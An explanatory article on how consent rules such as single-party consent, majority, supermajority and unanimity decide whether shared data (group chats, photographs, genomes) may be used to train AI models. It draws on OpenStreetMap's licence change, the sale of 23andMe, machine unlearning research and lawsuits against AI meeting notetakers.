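# Unanimity, majority and other consent rules for shared data in AI training

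## Shared data and the ways to combine several people's answers

Shared data is any record that several people made or appear in, or that describes several people, so that each has some claim over its use. Examples include group chats, family photographs, meeting recordings and genomes. Anyone with such a claim is a party to the record, whether or not they hold a copy. When someone wants to put the record to a new use, such as training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, one party may say yes, another may say no, and a third may never reply. A consent rule turns their answers into a single decision to permit or forbid the use.

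Anouk Ruhaak, a Mozilla Fellow, raised this problem early in an essay on "collective consent" for the Mozilla Foundation. Ruhaak asked whether one person should decide alone to share their DNA if it reveals facts about their whole family. If the family decides together, should it use "Majority vote? Unanimity?" Ruhaak did not pick a rule. The answer would probably depend on the size of the group, the sensitivity of the data, the number of decisions and the members' expertise. The only preference Ruhaak stated was for making it easy to replace the people who decide.

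### Three relations to one record

The members of a group chat create its record together. Each message has one author, but replies often reveal what the other person asked, so deleting one member's messages may leave much of what that member said readable. Where one member's part can be removed without leaving such traces, the group may not need a joint answer.

The people in a photograph appear in a record that someone else made, sometimes without knowing it exists. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *IDP-Bench*, list contact lists, calendar entries and AI-written meeting notes as other examples, alongside group photographs. They use the term interdependent privacy for situations in which others can reveal a person's data without that person's knowledge or consent.

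A person's genome also reveals information about relatives who had no part in recording it. If a woman learns that she inherited a variant linked to breast cancer, each of her full sisters has about an even chance of carrying it. If she publishes her result, her sisters lose some privacy too. Economists would call this a privacy externality, meaning a loss that one person's disclosure causes to someone else. Carelessness can have the same effect. In 2023, attackers used passwords leaked from other sites to enter 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe. According to News Sniffer's *UK watchdog fines 23andMe for 'profoundly damaging' data breach*, they used those accounts to download information, but not DNA records, about some 6.9 million people whom the site had matched as possible relations.

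In *Is this knowledge mine and nobody else's?*, Dheensa, Fenwick and Lucassen (2016) interviewed 33 people in England, nearly all of them patients with hereditary conditions. Almost all thought their genetic information belonged to the family. "I don't own the gene," one said. Many still wanted some control over where it went, and one thought that having no choice would leave a patient feeling "a bit powerless". None of the participants had withheld results from their relatives, so the sample leans towards people who share. The questions were also about warning relatives of illness, not giving data to companies.

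The interviews tested a model of medical confidentiality, proposed by the ethicists Parker and Lucassen, in which relatives hold genetic information in a "joint account". The metaphor leaves the consent rule open, since some joint bank accounts let either holder withdraw money and others require both to sign. In practice, the individual patient still comes first. *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* describes guidance under which doctors keep results confidential to the patient and tell relatives without the patient's consent only in rare cases.

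Courts have accepted that one record can concern several people at once. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his marked script. The CJEU, the European Union's highest court, held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because their content, purpose or effect linked them to him. The court found that this was true of the comments even though they were also information about the examiner.

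There must be a limit, however, on whom data counts as describing. Ruhaak points out that data about one thirty-something hipster may reveal patterns about others, whom insurers or landlords could then profile. If resemblance were enough to make someone a party, almost every record would have millions of parties, and no vote could include them all. A workable rule is to count information about particular, identifiable people but not information about a type of person. Under this rule, a named sister is a party to data about her cancer risk. *Privacy Implications of Contacting the At-Risk Relatives of Patients* reaches a similar view of Australian law, under which a relative's risk of inheriting a variant appears to be that relative's own personal information.

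### Rights without title

Copyright is the closest thing to ownership of shared data, but it covers only some cases. A member of a chat may hold copyright in messages that are original enough. A photographer usually holds copyright in a photograph, while the people in it usually do not. A genome has no author, so copyright does not cover it. Massey, Simperl and colleagues (2024), in *From co-generated data to generative AI*, found overlapping and sometimes conflicting frameworks of rights over data, but no all-encompassing property right.

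The law mostly gives people particular rights against whoever controls the data. The American Law Institute and European Law Institute's *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023), a set of model rules for legislators and courts, lists the rights to access the data, to have it corrected, to make the controller stop using it, and, in exceptional cases, to receive a share of the profits. Under the Principles, being the subject of the information gives a person the strongest claim, followed by producing it through one's own activity. Insignificant contributions do not count.

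Under the Principles, a party can make a controller stop using data only if the use causes or threatens significant harm to the party and its purpose is inconsistent with the way the party came to contribute. If a developer trained on chat messages that someone wrote to plan a holiday, that person could easily show the inconsistent purpose but would find it much harder to show actual or threatened significant harm.

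Data also differs from a house or a car because many people can hold copies and use them at the same time. Every member of a group chat has the whole conversation on their phone and can hand it over. If the chat had one owner, that person's consent would be enough. But when several people have limited rights against the same company and each can supply the record, somebody has to choose a rule for combining their answers into one.

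### What training does with a record

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a large collection of text, images or recordings well. Developers often copy this material from the web with automated tools. A language model guesses each next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after every batch of guesses. One chat changes them very little, though models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Training on a chat is hard to undo, because deleting the chat from the developer's files leaves the trained parameters as they were, and the sure remedy is to train again without it. The chat may also affect many later models, since the developer can reuse the collection and others can train on the first model's output. A person who shows a chat to a cousin knows who will read it,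 but anyone who uses any of these models might learn something from a chat used for training. Massey and colleagues note that developers often do not disclose what they trained on, so a party may never find out. A mistaken yes is therefore much harder to correct than a mistaken no, which the parties can reverse by agreeing later.

### The consent rules and the two defaults

Four common consent rules differ only in their quota, the share of yes votes they require. Under the single-consent rule, one party's yes is enough, and that party is often whoever uploads the record. Majority rule requires a yes from more than half of the parties. A supermajority rule requires a stated share above half, such as three quarters. Under the unanimity rule, every party must say yes, so each has a veto.

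The remaining option is for a chosen body to decide for the group. This may be a trustee, an elected committee or a data cooperative, an organisation whose members own it and vote on how it uses their data. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies", randomly selected panels that would hear from companies, regulators and privacy groups before deciding whether, and on what terms, a whole population's data may be used. Such a body still needs its own quota. Kyi and colleagues report that citizens' assemblies, the model for their proposal, often pass on only recommendations that more than 75 per cent of members support.

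Every rule also needs a default for people who don't answer. Silence counts as no under opt-in and as yes under opt-out. European data protection law requires opt-in wherever a company relies on consent, because consent must be an affirmative act. California's consumer privacy law mostly uses opt-out. Both laws were written for individuals deciding about their own data, but a group must also choose a default before it can count its votes.

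Suppose five friends share a chat and a developer asks to train an AI model on it. Ana, Ben and Chloe say yes, Dan says no, and Eva never answers.

| Consent rule | Yes votes needed | Opt-in (3 yes, 2 no) | Opt-out (4 yes, 1 no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-consent | 1 of 5 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Majority | 3 of 5 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Supermajority (three quarters) | 4 of 5 | Forbidden | Permitted |
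| Unanimity | 5 of 5 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Chosen body | Set by the body | Up to the body | Up to the body |

Under opt-in, the use is forbidden if the quota is three quarters but permitted if it is a majority. Keeping the quota at three quarters and switching to opt-out also permits the use. Dan's no blocks the use by itself only under unanimity. Under the three-quarters rule, it blocks the use only if Eva's silence also counts as no, and a yes from either of them would then make four and permit the use. If Dan had said yes, Eva's silence would have decided the outcome under unanimity, since opt-in would forbid the use and opt-out would permit it.

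In general, let *n* be the number of parties, *y* the number who say yes and *s* the number who stay silent. The yes share is *y*/*n* under opt-in and (*y* + *s*)/*n* under opt-out. If the quota is above the first figure and no higher than the second, the default alone decides the outcome. For the five friends, that gap runs from 60 to 80 per cent. In large groups, where most people ignore such requests, it can cover nearly every quota. Suppose that in an online group of 1,000 members, 50 say yes, 10 say no and 940 do not reply. The yes share is 5 per cent under opt-in and 99 per cent under opt-out. Whoever picks the default in effect picks the outcome, because the request fails under opt-in and passes under opt-out whether the rule is a simple majority or a nine-tenths supermajority.

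The defaults also change what the extreme rules mean. Under unanimity with opt-out, one person can block the use only by noticing the request and refusing. The single-consent rule with opt-out is looser still, because it permits the use unless every member actively refuses.

A group can also leave silent people out of the count. Massey and colleagues describe the terms of OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-built map of the world, under which a move to a different open licence needs a two-thirds vote of active contributors. People who have stopped editing and do not answer within three weeks lose their vote. In the chat, leaving out silent people would give three yes votes out of four, which is enough for a rule that requires at least three quarters but not for one that requires more than three quarters.

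Some groups can decide by discussion instead of voting. Kyi and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which participants made privacy choices for internet-connected devices together. They agreed in 97.5 per cent of the scenarios, after a little over three minutes on average. This is encouraging for small groups of friends, but it does not help when someone affected by the decision is absent from the discussion.

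### Who counts as a party

All of these calculations depend on how many people are counted as parties. Suppose the chat discusses at length the illness of Farid, a colleague who is not a member and does not know about the developer's request. If Farid counts, there are six parties. Under opt-in, the three yes votes are then exactly half, so there is no longer a majority to permit the use.

People in Farid's position are common in the data that AI companies already hold. Hussain and colleagues cite a journalist who pasted WhatsApp messages containing other people's information into a chatbot to get help with an article. The UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *What is personal information*, could help decide whether a mention makes someone a party. Its test, much like the CJEU's, is that whether information relates to a person depends on its content, the purpose of using it and its likely effect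 on that person. A discussion of Farid's diagnosis would easily meet this test. A message that only says "Farid says hi" probably should not give him a vote, which is consistent with the exclusion of insignificant contributions in the American and European principles.

Some parties are children, who may be unable to answer for themselves. California's law treats silence from people under 16 as a refusal and has a parent or guardian answer for those under 13. Parents are often parties to a family photograph too, so one adult may cast both their own vote and the child's. The child may later disagree with both votes.

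The dead have no claim under a law like the Irish statute at issue in Nowak's case, which defined personal data as data about a "living individual". But their genomes also describe their living children, who do have a claim. A group that wants to respect a dead member's wishes should be careful about how it counts that person, because under opt-in and unanimity a party who can never answer blocks the use for ever. Ruhaak suggests electing a representative for people who cannot take part, such as relatives not yet born, and this would also work for the dead.

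Ruhaak's general principle is that the group should include everyone the decision affects and nobody else. This is a sensible starting point, but the group cannot apply it by voting, because it would first need a list of voters. Someone outside the vote, whether a legislature, a platform or the developer, has to draw up that list, and a developer that wants the data has a reason to keep it short.

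At the scale of training data, software would have to do much of the work of identifying whose data is involved. Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models on 97 invented scenarios involving several people's data. Six of the eight recognised more than 90 per cent of the time that the data belonged to more than one person, but the correct answer was always yes, so a model that always answered yes would have scored full marks. Seven of the eight scored below 74 per cent at identifying the other people involved, and a consent rule cannot protect people who have not been identified. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

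## When one person's part can be taken out

The choice of quota matters to the five friends because the developer wants their whole chat. If someone could remove Dan's messages and leave a readable conversation that revealed nothing about him, each friend could decide whether to share their own messages, and nobody would outvote or block anyone else.

Splitting a record is worth trying before choosing a consent rule for it, because a joint decision can override somebody. A majority can override Dan, while a veto lets Dan stop three people from sharing words they wrote. Letting each person decide about their own part avoids both problems, and the group then needs a consent rule only for what it cannot split. A split works only if the remainder is still usable and no longer concerns the person who left. The second condition is usually harder to meet.

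### Messages, faces and genes

Suppose the chat has 1,000 messages, of which Dan wrote 200. In one of them he told the others that he had lost his job. Deleting his messages does not remove this news, because Ana answered "So sorry about the job, Dan" and Ben later asked whether he had found another. Chat apps also copy a quoted message into the reply. If 120 of the other friends' messages quote Dan or reveal something about him, taking him out properly means deleting 320 messages, and parts of the remaining conversation will be missing one side.

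Replacing Dan's name with a placeholder would let the friends keep many of those 120 messages. A stranger who reads "so sorry about the job" learns nothing about Dan unless details elsewhere in the chat, such as his town, his employer and his sister's name, identify him. If they do, the message concerns both its author and Dan, and the two need a way to decide whether to share it. The friends still need a consent rule, but perhaps for a few dozen messages instead of a thousand.

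Blurring a face leaves a photograph usable for most training. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) blurred the faces in a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Models trained on the blurred version lost about one percentage point of accuracy or less in recognising objects. But blurring doesn't reliably hide who someone is. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) trained neural networks on blurred and pixelated pictures of known people, and the networks could often name the person in a new picture. The attack needs labelled pictures of the candidates, which a social media company already has. Covering the face with a solid block defeats the attack, but clothes, tattoos and companions stay visible, so anyone who knows the family can still work out who the person is.

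Masking part of a genome is harder because people inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant in one place helps predict the variants near it. When James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, published his genome, he held back a single gene, APOE, one version of which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Nyholt, Yu and Visscher (2009), in *On Jim Watson's APOE status*, showed that the DNA on either side of the gap was enough to predict what he had hidden, and a much wider stretch then had to be removed. Watson knew which gene he wanted to hide, but a sister who objects to the publication of her sibling's genome may object to all of it.

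### OpenStreetMap's change of licence

OpenStreetMap probably made the most thorough attempt so far to remove people's contributions from a shared record one person at a time. Until 2012 it published its map data under a Creative Commons licence meant for creative works such as text and photographs. The foundation that supports the project wanted to move to the Open Database License, which was written for databases. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *We Are Changing The License* (2010), 55 per cent of its eligible members voted on the plan in December 2009, and 89 per cent of those voters said yes. The yes votes came from almost 49 per cent of all eligible members, so the plan would have narrowly failed if members who didn't vote had been counted as voting no.

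The members' vote only started the process. Contributors kept the rights in their own edits, so the foundation asked each of them to agree to the new terms and removed the data of those who did not from the live map. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Database License/Implementation Plan*, new contributors had to accept the terms from May 2010, existing ones could accept them voluntarily from August 2010, and from April 2011 nobody could edit without first answering yes or no. Wikipedia, by contrast, settled a similar change in 2009 with a single vote.

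Very few people refused the new terms, but far more did not answer. Collinson (2011), in *Announce*, a message to the project's mailing list, counted 406 refusals in June 2011, against more than 191,000 people contributing under the new terms. Two days later, Krueger (2011), in *Announce*, quoted database counts showing that 96,917 people who had edited the map had agreed and 86,764 had not, so explicit refusals made up fewer than one in 200 of those who had not agreed. Those who had agreed were only 53 per cent of editors, but they had made 89 per cent of the edits.

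Some contributors disliked the project's decision to treat silence as refusal. Jones (2012), in *Critical Mass for license change-over*, argued that most people who did not reply would not have minded. Jones had narrowly escaped a cycling accident, and thought it wrong that all of Jones's mapping would have been deleted if the accident had been fatal. Nelson (2012) proposed that people who never replied and had added fewer than about ten points should no longer have a say. Some 35,000 older contributors had not answered at the time. The project kept its default and removed the data of people who never replied, along with the data of those who refused.

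A program did the removal in July 2012, and OpenStreetMap's *Automated redactions complete* (2012) reported that more than 99 per cent of the data had survived. Much of the loss came from a few accounts. Collinson (2012), in *Critical Mass for license change-over*, had estimated that three refusers, together with old anonymous edits, accounted for about 0.86 per cent of all points on the map, mostly bulk imports.

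The figure of 99 per cent makes the change look easier than it was, because volunteers had already replaced some of the data. In February 2012 the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Contact And Remap Campaign* (2012) forecast the loss of 1.9 per cent of ways, the lines that represent roads and similar features, and asked mappers to contact nearby contributors who had not replied and redraw what they could. Losses were heaviest in Poland and Australia, and a reader in Cairo reported "big white spots all over the place". Another reader complained that main roads and whole villages had gone because early contributors who had since drifted away had mapped the most important things.

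Objects that several people had edited posed a different problem. Krueger calculated that in 2011 the original creator had agreed for 89.2 per cent of ways, but every editor had agreed for only 84.2 per cent. So 5 per cent of ways had a creator who had agreed and at least one later editor who had refused or not responded. Relations, which group objects into things such as bus routes, had the lowest share, with only 66.9 per cent edited solely by people who had agreed.

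The strictest way to handle such objects, which the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Data License/What is clean?* calls the "safe" approach, was to reject any object with an anonymous, refusing or silent editor anywhere in its history. This amounts to requiring unanimous opt-in for every road and restaurant. The wiki's contributors preferred to remove only what survived of an unwilling person's work. The wiki's *Open Database License/Changes in the API* shows how this worked for one restaurant.

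| Version | Editor | What the map recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreed | Restaurant | Kept |
| 2 | Declined | Restaurant, pizza | Hidden |
| 3 | Agreed | Restaurant, pizza, "Luigi's" | Hidden |
| 4 | The program | Restaurant, "Luigi's" | Now on the map |

The third editor had agreed to everything, but the program hid that editor's version too because the version still contained the word "pizza" from the person who declined. The program kept the name only because it could tell exactly who had added what.

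This approach still required judgement. If one unwilling editor adds a point and another deletes it, undoing the first edit means deleting the point and undoing the second means restoring it. The wiki's contributors resolved this "deletion paradox" by deciding that a deletion leaves nothing to remove. They also treated a point as clean if a willing mapper had later moved it, trusting that the mapper had found the new position independently. A reader of the July announcement alleged that people had abused this trust by shifting many points a small fixed distance. The tools that forecast the losses could not follow roads that mappers had split or merged.

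OpenStreetMap had advantages that most groups lack. It kept a full history of who had changed what, and volunteers could survey the streets again, which is impossible with a conversation. In *Happy ODbL Planet Anniversary!*, written ten years later, the mapper Zverik (2022) recalls that volunteers had to do some of the mapping twice but that the work went better than expected. The contributors had written the map but were not its subjects, so it was enough to remove what they had added. Dan is a subject of the chat as well as an author, so deleting his messages does not fully remove him from it. Even OpenStreetMap chose not to repeat the exercise, and its new terms let active contributors decide later licence changes by a two-thirds vote.

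### How much of a genome belongs to relatives

A genome has no edit history that assigns each part to one person. Each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, so the expected share between two relatives halves with each parent-child step on the path that connects them. Full siblings are two steps apart through each of two parents, which gives 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. First cousins are four steps apart through each of two grandparents, which gives 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. Third cousins are eight steps apart through each of two great-great-grandparents, which gives 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128. These averages cover only recently inherited DNA, since all human genomes are alike in most places.

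Masking a person's genome to protect their sister would mean removing the half that she shares, but nobody can tell which half that is without reading hers too. Removing everything she might share would remove the whole genome.

Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *My sister's keeper?*, measured how much one sibling's genome reveals about another's. At 65 per cent of the places they examined, one child had two copies of the common variant and the rarer variant had a frequency of at most 20 per cent. At those places, they inferred the other sibling's variants correctly 91.9 per cent of the time.

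Some of that accuracy comes from how common the common variant is. If the rarer variant has a frequency of 20 per cent, a stranger has two common copies with probability 0.8², or 64 per cent. If one sister has two common copies, the other has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both of the same copies, an even chance of inheriting one, and a one-in-four chance of inheriting neither. Her probability of also having two common copies is 1/4 + (1/2 × 0.8) + (1/4 × 0.64), or 81 per cent. If one sister consents, a company can therefore guess the other's variants much better at a very large number of places, whether or not the other consents.

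### Finding people through their cousins

Third cousins share too little DNA to reveal much about each other's health, but they may share enough to identify each other. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Erlich, Shor and colleagues used data on 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60 per cent of searches for a person of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative.

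An earlier version of the study, *Re-identification of genomic data using long range familial searches* (2018), describes the design in detail and uses data from 600,000 people. The researchers compared every pair, looking for long identical stretches of DNA. They left out first cousins and closer relatives, who often send in their kits together and would have inflated the results. In this smaller collection, 46 per cent of searches found a match typical of a third cousin or closer. The researchers also ran thirty searches by hand in GEDmatch, a site to which about a million people had uploaded their DNA files, and found matches of that strength 75 per cent of the time.

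A match with a typical third cousin leaves about 850 relatives who might be the person sought. Erlich and colleagues simulated how far a few ordinary facts would narrow that list. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles reduces it to about 369. Adding their age to within ten years reduces it to 33, and adding their sex leaves 16 or 17. With an exact year of birth, the list falls to one or two. The search also depends on good family records. In the Golden State Killer case, a series of murders in California, five genealogists took four months to get from a distant cousin in GEDmatch to the culprit.

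A DNA database can be used to trace most people through their relatives even if it covers only a small share of the population. If couples have 2.5 children on average, a person has about 188 third cousins. Suppose 2 per cent of the population, chosen at random, have taken a test. The chance that none of the 188 is among them is 0.98¹⁸⁸, or about 2 per cent, so people who never took a test would have no effective way of refusing. This calculation is rough because some third cousins share no detectable DNA and test-takers are not a random sample. A fuller model by Erlich and colleagues, which also assumes random sampling, gave a similar result for Americans of European descent.

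Later work has mostly made the problem look larger. *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs* reports that relative-matching databases included 53 million people in 2025 and have helped resolve over 1,600 criminal cases and cases of unidentified bodies. *Attacks on genetic privacy via uploads to genealogical databases*, by Edge and Coop (2020), showed that an attacker could reconstruct parts of a member's DNA by uploading chosen genomes and seeing where they matched. GEDmatch was more vulnerable to this than several of its competitors. Some services have added protections, and *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention* reports that only GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA allow police searches, with members opting in, but each member decides individually and their cousins have no say.

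This makes it harder to decide who is a party. Counting only identifiable people kept the list short for a chat, but family searches make hundreds of distant cousins identifiable in principle, and giving them all a veto would make every genome unusable. It seems more sensible to choose the parties by how much the record reveals about them. A genome reveals a good deal about the health of a sister or a child, so they should have some say in its use. It reveals little about a third cousin except their identity, which a ban on searching the collection for relatives would protect without a vote.

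### The Lacks family and the sale of 23andMe

In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks, a patient with cervical cancer, without asking her. The cells, known as HeLa, have grown in laboratories ever since. In March 2013 researchers in Germany published the cells' genome without consulting her descendants, and withdrew it when family members objected. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, then negotiated with the family. *Family matters* (Hudson and Collins, 2013), written by two of the agency's leaders, describes the result.

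The Lacks family could have asked for open publication or no release, but chose controlled access. Scientists must apply to use the full sequence, for medical research only, and a working group advises on each application. Two of the group's six original members came from the family, so the family could influence its advice but not block a decision. The agreement could not bind everyone, because laboratories worldwide already had HeLa cells and anyone with a sequencing machine could sequence them again. Still, it gave relatives a say over someone else's genome, which ordinary consent forms do not. Some Indigenous peoples go further and require the community's approval for genetic research on its members.

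Customers' relatives had no say in the sale of 23andMe. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding genetic data on about 15 million customers. In June a court approved its sale for $305 million to a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of the company. 23andMe told customers about the sale and let them delete their data, but did not ask them to approve it, although more than two dozen states had gone to court to demand this. By June some 1.9 million customers had asked for deletion, and the silence of the rest counted as consent.

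A relative who had never been a customer had nothing to delete and received no notice. Customers who deleted their data were only partly protected. A woman could delete her own file, but her brother's file, with about half of her DNA in it, still went to the new owner.

### After training

A person's part is easiest to take out before training starts. Machine unlearning methods alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes one exact method, which divides the data into many portions, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only one of these models. Developers do not usually build large language models this way, because a single model trained on all the data performs better.

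Most methods for removing data from language models are approximate. They train the finished model a little further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers, which often hides the knowledge without removing it. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models that retained 21 per cent of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers stored each parameter less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent.

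More robust methods take almost as much computation as retraining from scratch. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a damaged copy of a partly unlearned model to imitate the undamaged one. On small artificial tasks, the result resisted attempts to recover the removed knowledge as well as a model retrained without the data, but the method took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation as retraining. These experiments also removed whole subjects or skills. It may be hard to show that unlearning a single chat has had any effect, since a model that has forgotten the chat and one that avoids repeating it can give the same answers.

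The *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), drawn up for libraries and archives, describes broad training as absorbing collections into a model "irreversibly" and recommends a presumption against approving it. It favors retrieval, in which a system looks documents up when it answers a question and the library can withdraw them later. The same compromise would suit a divided group chat, because the friends could let an AI system search the chat and Dan could still change his mind.

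Full retraining remains the reliable remedy, but it is expensive. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of processor time to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, its 2024 language model. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is about $62 million before salaries and failed experiments, and the strongest models of 2026 probably cost more. No developer will spend that on Dan's behalf. Leaving his messages out of the next model costs very little, so a late refusal can still have some effect, but it cannot change existing models. Meta also published Llama's parameters for anyone to download, so even full retraining would not recall the copies other people hold.

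## When one person's consent is enough

Somebody still has to give or refuse permission for data the friends cannot split, and in practice one person usually does. Companies that run chatbots and meeting recorders mostly tie permission for training to an account, which has one holder. They rarely present this as a rule for groups, but it works as the single-consent rule because the holder's yes covers everyone whose words are in the record.

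### Whose setting decides

Suppose Ana pastes the friends' chat into ChatGPT and asks for a summary. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, sharing for training is on by default in personal accounts, and the account holder can turn it off. Ana's setting, not Dan's, therefore decides whether OpenAI may train on Dan's messages. Even if Ana has opted out, rating an answer with a thumbs up or down can allow OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

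OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot in which up to twenty people could talk with each other and the chatbot. Everyone had to accept an invitation, and the chatbot would not use anyone's personal memories in the group. OpenAI did not say whether it would train on these conversations, as BGR's *ChatGPT Group Chats Now Available In Select Markets* pointed out at the time. It also did not say whose training setting would count if members had chosen differently. Each setting could cover only that member's messages, one member's sharing could release the whole chat, or one member's opt-out could protect it. OpenAI stopped allowing new group chats in July 2026, and its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* does not mention training either.

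Meta has told users of its messaging apps that it does not train on their private messages unless they or someone else in the chat shares those messages with its AI, so one member's consent is enough. In 2025, Meta's WhatsApp added a setting, off by default, that stops members from exporting a chat or using the chat's messages in AI features, though they can still take screenshots.

In workplace chat, the employer usually decides. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless the organisation opts in. Slack, a workplace messaging service, drew complaints in 2024 when users noticed that it trained some of its models, such as those that suggest emoji, on customers' messages unless the workspace owner wrote in to object. Slack said it did not train generative models this way. Under either default, one organisation decides for all its employees and for any clients who write to them.

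*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Granola, an AI assistant that records, transcribes and summarises meetings. The plaintiff alleges that Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models by default on some plans. The customer can opt out, but other people in the meeting cannot unless they have accounts too. Otter.ai, a competitor, expects everyone's consent but makes the customer responsible for getting it. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Otter's privacy policy, which tells customers to obtain consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". Otter still has the recording if the customer fails to do so.

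### The case for the rule

The best argument for the single-consent rule starts from people's freedom to talk about their own lives, which few would deny. Ana took part in the conversation, so it is part of her life as well as Dan's. She can tell her sister about it or put it in a memoir without getting four people's consent. If she can describe it to anyone, perhaps she can also show it to a developer.

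But describing a conversation differs from handing over a transcript. When Ana retells what Dan said, she chooses what to include, and her listener may doubt her memory. The chat log has Dan's exact words, with dates. Ana could instead contribute only her own messages. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on Neon, an app that paid people to record their phone calls and sold the recordings to AI companies. Neon said it kept only the user's side of a call unless both callers had the app. It went offline that September after a security flaw exposed users' calls, but it showed that a company can buy one side of a conversation. Ana's right to tell her own story gives her control over her messages, but it isn't enough to justify giving away Dan's.

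Defenders of the rule therefore add that Dan accepted the risk when he spoke. Anyone who writes to four friends knows that one of them may repeat it. Four US Supreme Court justices reasoned similarly in *United States v. White* (1971), a case about a police informant who wore a hidden transmitter. They concluded that a suspect who confides in someone risks having the listener report it to the police, and that transmitting the conversation makes no constitutional difference. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that widespread bugging would smother the "frivolous, impetuous, sacrilegious, and defiant discourse" of daily life. Harlan's worry applies more to training than to gossip, because training leaves a permanent copy of an offhand remark in a company's files.

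Knowing about a risk is also different from agreeing to it. Someone who gives a neighbour a key knows that the neighbour could read their letters, but has not given permission to read them. *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent* (Lovato, Allard and colleagues, 2020) lists four conditions for valid consent: the person has accurate information, is free from coercion, agrees knowingly and intentionally, and authorises a specific course of action. As consent to training, Dan's decision to write in a chat in 2019 fails at least the first and last conditions. The argument that taking part implies consent is stronger for someone who joins a chat after a clear notice that its messages may train a model.

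The last premise, that asking everyone is impractical, is true of an old group with abandoned accounts, and of people like Farid, whom the chat discusses but who never joined it. It is much less true of a live meeting, where the software is already connected to every participant and could put a question on each screen. ChatGPT's group chats required every member to accept an invitation, and OpenAI could have asked about training then. ZwillGen advises companies whose products depend on other people's consent to obtain it themselves or make the product unusable without it.

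Even where asking is expensive, the one-person rule saves money partly by making refusal very unlikely. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is then 41 per cent in a group of five (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88 per cent in a group of twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰). Friends often think alike, which would lower these figures, but an opt-out default would raise them. In a large group, permission is close to automatic under this rule, even when nearly everyone objects.

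### One-party and all-party recording

US law on recording conversations has long used both the single-consent rule and unanimity. The federal Wiretap Act generally lets someone record a conversation if one party consents, and most states have the same rule. About a dozen, depending on how one counts, require every party's consent in at least some situations. The best-known example is California, where Section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties. Anyone recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving a financial loss.

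When a call crosses state lines, courts may have to choose which state's consent rule applies. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), employees of a brokerage in Georgia, a one-party state, had recorded calls with clients in California. The California Supreme Court applied California's all-party rule but declined to award damages for past recordings. Companies therefore have a reason to ask everyone on a call for consent if they don't know where each person is.

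All-party consent is less strict in practice than it sounds, because people can consent by staying on the line after a warning. In the terms used for group chats, this is a unanimity rule with an opt-out default. Anyone can still hang up to keep their own words from being recorded, but someone calling about a medical bill may have little choice but to stay on the line.

Defenders of the one-party rule can fairly point out that it has not stopped people in New York from talking on the phone, but this is weak evidence about how they would talk if they expected every call to become training data. For most of the rule's history, few people recorded their calls, and somebody had to listen to a recording to learn anything from it. An AI notetaker records and transcribes every meeting by default, and a developer can reuse all the transcripts at once.

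### The notetaker lawsuits

Several US lawsuits now depend on whether one participant's consent to a recording also covers the company that makes the tool. The most advanced began with *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), a proposed class action that the court in northern California later consolidated with similar complaints. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*, the plaintiffs attended meetings but had no Otter accounts. They allege that Otter's assistant joined their meetings automatically, recorded them without everyone's consent, created voiceprints to recognise speakers and used the recordings and transcripts to train its models. eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* notes that Otter discloses the training in its privacy policy, but a guest in someone else's meeting has little reason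 to read that policy.

Otter replied that it was only a service acting for the account holder, like a tape recorder with better software, which would mean it was not a third party listening in. Judges in California have disagreed about how to test this. Some treat a vendor as an extension of its customer unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes, while others treat it as a third party if it is merely capable of doing so. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Judge Susan Illston chose the stricter capability test in a case against ConverseNow, whose AI takes restaurant orders by phone.

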